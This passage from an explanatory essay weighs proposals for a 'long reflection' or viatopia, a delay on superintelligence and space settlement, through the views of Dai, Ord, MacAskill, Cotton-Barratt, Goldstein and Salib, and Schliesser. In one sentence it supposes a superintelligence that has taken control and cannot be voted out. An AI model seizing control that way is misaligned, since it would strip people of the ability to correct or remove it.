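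Dai specifically feared that a society dominated by such a movement would abandon the delay and quickly build a superintelligence with the movement's values locked into it. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. Another participant argued that morals improve fairly predictably as societies grow richer, citing the rejection of slavery and greater openness to gay rights. Dai replied that a good long-term trend does not help if one bad episode can end it. New technology might also stop such movements from fading as they did in the past.

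The danger grows with the length of the pause, as existential risk does. Even a 1% chance per century of such a movement would make it more likely than not that one broke a pause of 10,000 years. The argument applies even to the narrow reading, since superintelligence would be on almost any short list of things to delay. Without a pause, humanity would build superintelligence under whatever values prevailed at the time, which could also be bad. But the argument counts against pausing in particular, because the people most likely to build it during a pause are those sure enough of themselves to break the rules, and the values they locked in would probably be unusually dogmatic. Dai still thought a delay might be worth pushing for, because he was also pessimistic about the more direct routes to safe AI.

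### Whether people need more than time

In July 2026, Dai proposed a different name and a different diagnosis. The term "long reflection", he argues in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, suggests that people mainly lack time to think. He believes they also lack the competence to reflect well, and he lists eight flaws that seem hard to fix even with AI assistance or greater intelligence:

- People have no workable moral framework, because each of the main theories has serious problems.
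- They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy.
- They overestimate their ability at both.
- In practice, human morality is a kind of status game that discourages careful philosophy and strategy in most places.
- People care a great deal about power and status, which not everyone can have, but rarely discuss this when they plan for the long term.
- Flattery, hero worship and plausible arguments can easily mislead them.
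- They don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to get better at it.
- They don't realise how flawed they are, and therefore trust partial solutions too much.

As evidence of overconfidence, Dai cites the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the early years of MIRI, an AI safety research institute. He says both tried to do as much good as possible while taking their own judgement for granted. One commenter thought FTX showed fraud and bad incentives instead. They also defended the status game, because status motivates much useful work and a society that honoured philosophy above all else might get little done. Dai's list is a set of judgements and doesn't measure how serious each flaw is, but several of the flaws would directly affect a long reflection. More time does not help people who are confidently using a bad method, and it gives manipulators longer to work.

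Most of these flaws are equally objections to going ahead without a pause, because the same people would then make irreversible choices sooner and with less chance to notice their mistakes. The flaws give less reason to hope that a pause would succeed, but more reason for caution. Dai takes them as a reason for caution, and thinks humans are not ready to build extremely powerful technologies.

His main source of hope is that people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these problems over very long periods. He therefore wants to preserve the conditions that allowed this progress and to give nobody the power to derail it permanently. Another commenter finds the progress less mysterious, and argues that machines and wealth made it easier to do without slavery and gave people more time for moral questions. If this is right, or if Dai was right in 2021 that competition spread good habits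 of reasoning, then a pause that stopped growth and competition would remove some of the conditions he wants to preserve. A pause on superintelligence alone would leave them largely intact.

Continuing to develop AI could also make it harder for people to reflect well. Dai has warned that AI may be worse at philosophy and long-term strategy than at other work, partly because training it takes either large amounts of data or fast, cheap feedback, and both fields lack these. If humanity delays a pause until AI is more capable, he expects AI to speed up science, technology and the manipulation of people much more than the fields people need to reflect well.

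## Looser versions, and whether they escape the objections

Ord restated the proposal in 2026, in his comments under *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He wrote that he and MacAskill would delay only "radical technologies and choices", such as building superintelligence or spreading humanity through the galaxy, and that neither of them had proposed banning all new technology until someone proved it safe or until the whole reflection was over.

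Ord therefore now holds the narrow reading. His charge that Hanson attacked a "straw man" is less convincing, because Hanson objected to a pause on practically irreversible change, not a ban on new technology, and Ord's test in *The Precipice* could cover much of that change. Ord says his views have become sharper since the book but don't contradict it.

Under the restated proposal, people would hold back a dangerous technology until they were sure its risk was low, found a safer version, or concluded that the risk was unavoidable. In the meantime, they would rely on narrower, safer tools, such as Wikipedia and theorem-proving software. Afterward, they would adopt whatever seemed worth having. The proposal weakens the last step of Hanson's argument, because no single vote would end the reflection. A small group might still block one technology indefinitely, but that would not hold up everything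 else.

Ord doesn't want a formal structure for the reflection, because it might trap people in a bad process. He points out that philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have greatly improved human morals over three thousand years without one, often when few people were free to think about such questions. If humanity removes the traps and gives this untidy process long enough, ideally thousands of years, he expects it to succeed. The historical record is encouraging but limited evidence, because humanity has run the process only once and nobody knows how often it would go well if history were repeated.

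Dai replied that humanity can be secure only after it has largely corrected its flaws, because flawed people might go off course or stop too early out of overconfidence. Ord still thinks that security should mostly come first, but he called the strict order of phases a simplification. He expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. This looser version answers much of Stocker's objection to the order of the phases, but it requires someone to keep watching for traps, and act on them, for thousands of years.

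### What the narrow version would still have to control

The narrow reading permits the ordinary change that Hanson says nobody could stop, but such change could decide much of the future while people reflect. Suppose a community makes up 1% of the world's population and grows 0.2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else. It would make up about 7% after 1,000 years and about 80% after 3,000. If most children kept their parents' values, birth rates would settle much of the debate without anyone taking a radical step.

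Real growth rates don't hold steady for that long, and many children reject their parents' values. Ord could also reply that this isn't lock-in, since people could still change their minds. But Hanson's point about the difficulty of reversal still applies, because the community might by then be too large for anyone to persuade or outvote. Proponents can allow such changes, in which case the reflection doesn't protect against them, or they can intervene, as with MacAskill's 2022 limits on population. Each such intervention brings the narrow reading closer to the broad one.

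A delay on superintelligence also needs enforcement in every country, since one successful project could end the delay. Enforcement would probably get harder with time. Suppose a superintelligence project needs $100 billion of computing today and the cost halves every two years. After 40 years it would cost less than $100,000, and inspectors who began with a few huge data centres would have to watch ordinary businesses. Governments could slow the fall in cost by restricting chip design and AI research, but that would lengthen the short list of delayed technologies.

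Even if the discussion stayed informal, the ban would need laws, inspectors and penalties. Ord's historical example doesn't show otherwise. People made moral progress without a formal structure, but they did not have to spend thousands of years keeping every country from using an invention.

Governments are far from agreeing to such a delay. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called on the United States and China to slow AI development, but both countries' leaders seemed uninterested, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). Later that month the two governments agreed only to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel (Reuters, excerpted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026).

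### Reflection without a separate phase

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, avoids the term "long reflection" because reflection may not be a distinct phase. In a 2024 passage that Aldred quotes, he suggests reflection could continue "into the deep future", with people taking up new and perhaps local questions as they arise. His goal is good reflective governance, a way of making decisions that is sound enough to keep improving itself. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel 2025) contrasts this approach with a single process that works out in advance how the whole future should go.

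This version has no end for anyone to veto. It also lets the thinking start before humanity has finished making itself safe, and people would learn from acting along the way. But it leaves open which actions have to wait. If two settlements were 100 light years apart, a question and its answer would take 200 years, so each settlement would have to decide most things alone. That would work for questions about its own cities, but not for whether to send self-replicating probes to a galaxy that both wanted. Aldred thinks humanity should plausibly start expanding before the reflection is over, but found almost nothing written about how an institution could coordinate across such distances.

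Cotton-Barratt also thinks there is "sort of a race" to have a good process steer the future before a bad one does (*Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, 2025). The first process to take control might be hard to replace, whether or not it was good. A dictatorship whose officials debated carefully among themselves could also protect its way of making decisions. Cotton-Barratt thinks people don't yet understand good reflection well enough to commit to a particular design, but a race could push them to choose one too early.

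One practical suggestion in Cotton-Barratt's *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* (2024) is to give higher priority to AI applications that help people become wiser, cooperate and reflect. Nobody would need to be forced to use them, so Hanson's argument about world government does not apply. But voluntary tools would not stop a group that prefers to act first.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia. In *Viatopia*, a January 2026 Forethought essay, he compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can see that a good education would help. He rejects utopian plans because people in every generation have been wrong about the perfect society. He also thinks solving urgent problems one by one is not enough, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and people would need a way to rank them.

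His list of conditions is provisional. It starts with things that a society could use whatever future it wanted:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other competition that leaves people worse off overall
- the ability to benefit from trade
- very low catastrophic risk

He adds conditions that would help a society steer:

- a wide variety of futures remain possible
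- people are able and motivated to reflect on their values
- better arguments and ideas win out over time in collective debate
- decision-making processes help people achieve what they value
- the arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them

None of this requires a halt to economic growth, so Larks's objection to a stagnant economy does not apply. The reflection might also be short. In a footnote to the EA Forum version of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) says that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the process need not take long in calendar time. A ten-year reflection would end before most of the slow, correlated changes in Hanson's argument had built up.

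However, the list leaves the hardest choices open. Keeping many futures possible conflicts with making the arrangements hard to overturn. Requiring a large majority to change them would give a minority the kind of veto that worries Hanson, but if a bare majority could change them, they might be overturned in the first crisis.

MacAskill's formal definition causes a different problem. He defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If extinction has a value of zero, a society with a 50% chance of a best feasible outcome and a 50% chance of extinction would qualify, even though it would fail the condition of very low catastrophic risk. The list is therefore a better guide to what he wants than the threshold.

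In a comment on the EA Forum version, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's example of the teenager partly answers this, since it is often easier to see that more knowledge or safety would help than to choose a final goal. Dai, another commenter, objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a society can't simply arrange for the better ones to win. He thinks it would first need a convincing account of how to reason about philosophical questions, and nobody has one.

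The concept escapes many of Hanson's objections because it doesn't yet specify any institutions. MacAskill promises more concrete proposals in later essays, and those would have to set out who may stop whom from doing what.

### Before or after superintelligence

Ord says he pictured the reflection happening before superintelligence and thinks MacAskill did too. He sees no need for humanity to take the risk of building superintelligence first. MacAskill's early descriptions fit this poorly. In the 2018 interviews excerpted by MichaelA, humanity starts with "vast intelligence" and AI systems already run the economy, though MacAskill may have meant enhanced humans or AI short of superintelligence. He presents viatopia, by contrast, as a goal for society after superintelligence.

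The timing determines who would have to enforce the restraint. Before superintelligence, governments would have only human officials and limited AI tools to stop rivals from building something that could bring enormous wealth and military power. Such an enforcement agency would struggle to dominate the world, but a determined country might easily defy it. Stocker's doubt that anyone could keep up the pause therefore applies most strongly to Ord's timing.

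In MacAskill's 2018 version, capable AI already exists, and humanity mainly has to put off settling space and committing to any one form of civilisation. AI could make enforcement much easier by watching every launch site. But MacAskill wanted people to keep making the moral judgements, and to do that they would need to stay in charge of machines far more capable than themselves.

After superintelligence, whoever controlled the most powerful systems could probably enforce almost any rule and might be impossible to remove. If several groups controlled rival systems, no single group could impose its values, but they would again have to agree on what should wait and how to punish a defector. Mathers noted that MacAskill's essay doesn't mention concentration of power or wealth. This is a serious omission, because delaying a pause until after superintelligence would make it easier to enforce but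 would also make the enforcer more dangerous.

### The case for keeping liberal institutions

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib think humanity should rely on the institutions it already has. *Liberalism Forever*, their paper published in August 2026 by the Institute for Law and AI, calls both viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal". They mean that the proposals sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. By liberalism they mean market economies under democratic government.

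They compare today's longtermists, who give great weight to the effects of their actions on the far future, to Karl Marx. Marx saw real problems in early industrial society, such as low wages and concentrated wealth, and predicted a crisis. In their account, he failed to foresee that markets and democracies would respond with rising wages and the welfare state. They think longtermists likewise project dangers forward without asking how institutions would react.

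Goldstein and Salib argue that market prices draw out knowledge that people could not simply report to a planner, and that competition rewards innovation. Their case for democracy relies heavily on error correction. Voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, because they can notice that things are going badly and remove the government. They expect error correction to matter more in the far future, when people will be less certain which policies work and long-lived dictators could keep bad ones in place for longer.

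They then argue that liberal societies tend to grow and that growth brings radical change. At 3% a year, an economy becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years (they give a figure of about 360). They conclude that a 200-year reflection could prepare people for such change only by first blocking even modest growth. This is a good objection to the broad reading, but the narrow reading does not try to prepare for all the effects of growth, so it doesn't have to block them.

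Goldstein and Salib also ask whether the reflection would need bans on AI development and space settlement. Ord's version would need at least a ban on superintelligence and on spreading through the galaxy, but a ban on one dangerous technology isn't necessarily illiberal. Democracies joined the Biological Weapons Convention through ordinary treaty-making. Goldstein and Salib also want governments to correct externalities, the costs that a transaction imposes on outsiders. They argue that harmful externalities are usually local, like the risk of a car crash. Human extinction would be a clear exception, and a liberal government would have a standard reason to prevent it. But the convention has no inspectors, and a ban that had to catch every violation would interfere with people's lives far more.

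Their argument from error correction also fails for irreversible decisions, where the proposal matters most. Voters can remove a government after a bad budget, but they can't recall a fleet of probes or vote out a superintelligence that has taken control. Goldstein and Salib would manage space through property rights and trade. They note that the American government broke up Standard Oil when it became too powerful, but no government could do that to settlers beyond its reach.

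They suggest another interpretation, in which liberal society has already been conducting a long reflection for centuries, but then they are unsure what new process the proponents want. Ord's 2026 comments answer this fairly directly. He wants humanity to continue the existing process and not cut it off with an irreversible step, so his version mainly adds the delay.

Goldstein and Salib think that if superintelligence carried out the reflection and its conclusions differed sharply from people's own, people would face a choice. They could force society to obey, which would be illiberal, or let the AI argue its case like anyone else, in which case it might persuade nobody. MacAskill's 2018 proposal already favours persuasion. Relying on persuasion would be liberal, but it would not guarantee a better result than what people would have chosen anyway.

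Goldstein and Salib worry about viatopia for a different reason. They imagine a small group with good morals that seizes power and has a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the physical maximum. A liberal strategy would certainly produce one worth 45%. The coup has an expected value of only 10% of the maximum, but it is the only plan with any chance of reaching the threshold for viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are not sure which plan MacAskill's view recommends. MacAskill defines which societies count as viatopias without saying that anyone should maximise the chance of reaching one, so he can prefer the liberal strategy. He also allows for the view that a future reached through a dictator's seizure of power could never count as near-best. The example still shows that the threshold is a poor guide to action.

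These disputes stem from a disagreement about what makes a future good. Goldstein and Salib mostly measure welfare by how well people satisfy their preferences, so they think a society could do well even if its values never improved. They acknowledge that lock-in is more worrying on other theories of welfare. MacAskill began from the fear that people's preferences are morally wrong. For example, a market can supply cheap meat very efficiently, but its prices don't reflect the animals' suffering because animals cannot buy anything.

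Arel's more practical reason to go beyond existing institutions is that very fast AI progress could strengthen the harmful parts of the current system, such as addictive products and power-seeking organisations, before governments could react. Goldstein and Salib would treat many of these as market failures for taxes and regulation to correct, so they and Arel disagree largely about speed, and neither side shows how fast institutions could adapt. Arel accepts that most of the current system might remain, but also wants new international governance, because a country that adopted viatopia alone might lose out to less cautious rivals. Hanson's worry about global coordination therefore applies here too.

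The liberal alternative would need some entrenched rules of its own. Goldstein and Salib note that if every AI had a vote, anyone with enough computing power could win elections by creating voters. They suggest limiting AIs' share of the vote or how fast AIs can reproduce, and think many such rules should be constitutional, so that an ordinary majority couldn't change them. Like Ord, they would deliberately make some commitments hard to reverse.

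### Who could agree to it

A restraint on the whole world also raises the question of consent. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) accuses MacAskill and his movement of claiming the authority to act as "humanity's legislators" without anyone's consent. Schliesser was attacking MacAskill's wider project of shaping future values and does not mention the long reflection, but his objection also applies there, since a few people would be proposing limits on what everyone else may do for centuries.

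Schliesser also notes that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting value lock-in resulted from conquest. He would like more attention to institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse. One of his examples is China's Hundred Schools of Thought, an unusually creative period in philosophy when rival states were at war. He doesn't think diversity requires war. A few striking periods cannot show how much political division contributed, but the example does suggest that a single authority strong enough to protect the reflection might reduce the variety of ideas that makes it worthwhile.

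Defenders can reply that a book can only propose a policy, and that the long reflection is meant to leave the final choice to later generations. They can also point out that nobody has asked humanity for permission to build superintelligence, which is a fair reply to anyone who treats going ahead as the neutral option. But it gives the proponents no authority of their own, and people who lived and died during the pause would lose the chance to use whatever it delayed.

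Ord's short list of delays would have a much better claim to consent if elected governments agreed to it by treaty than if philosophers or AI companies imposed it. That claim would still be incomplete, because many people live under governments they didn't choose. Treaties also commonly let members withdraw. If countries capable of building superintelligence could leave, the delay would last only as long as all of them wanted it to. A treaty that barred withdrawal would bind later generations to a restriction they had never accepted.
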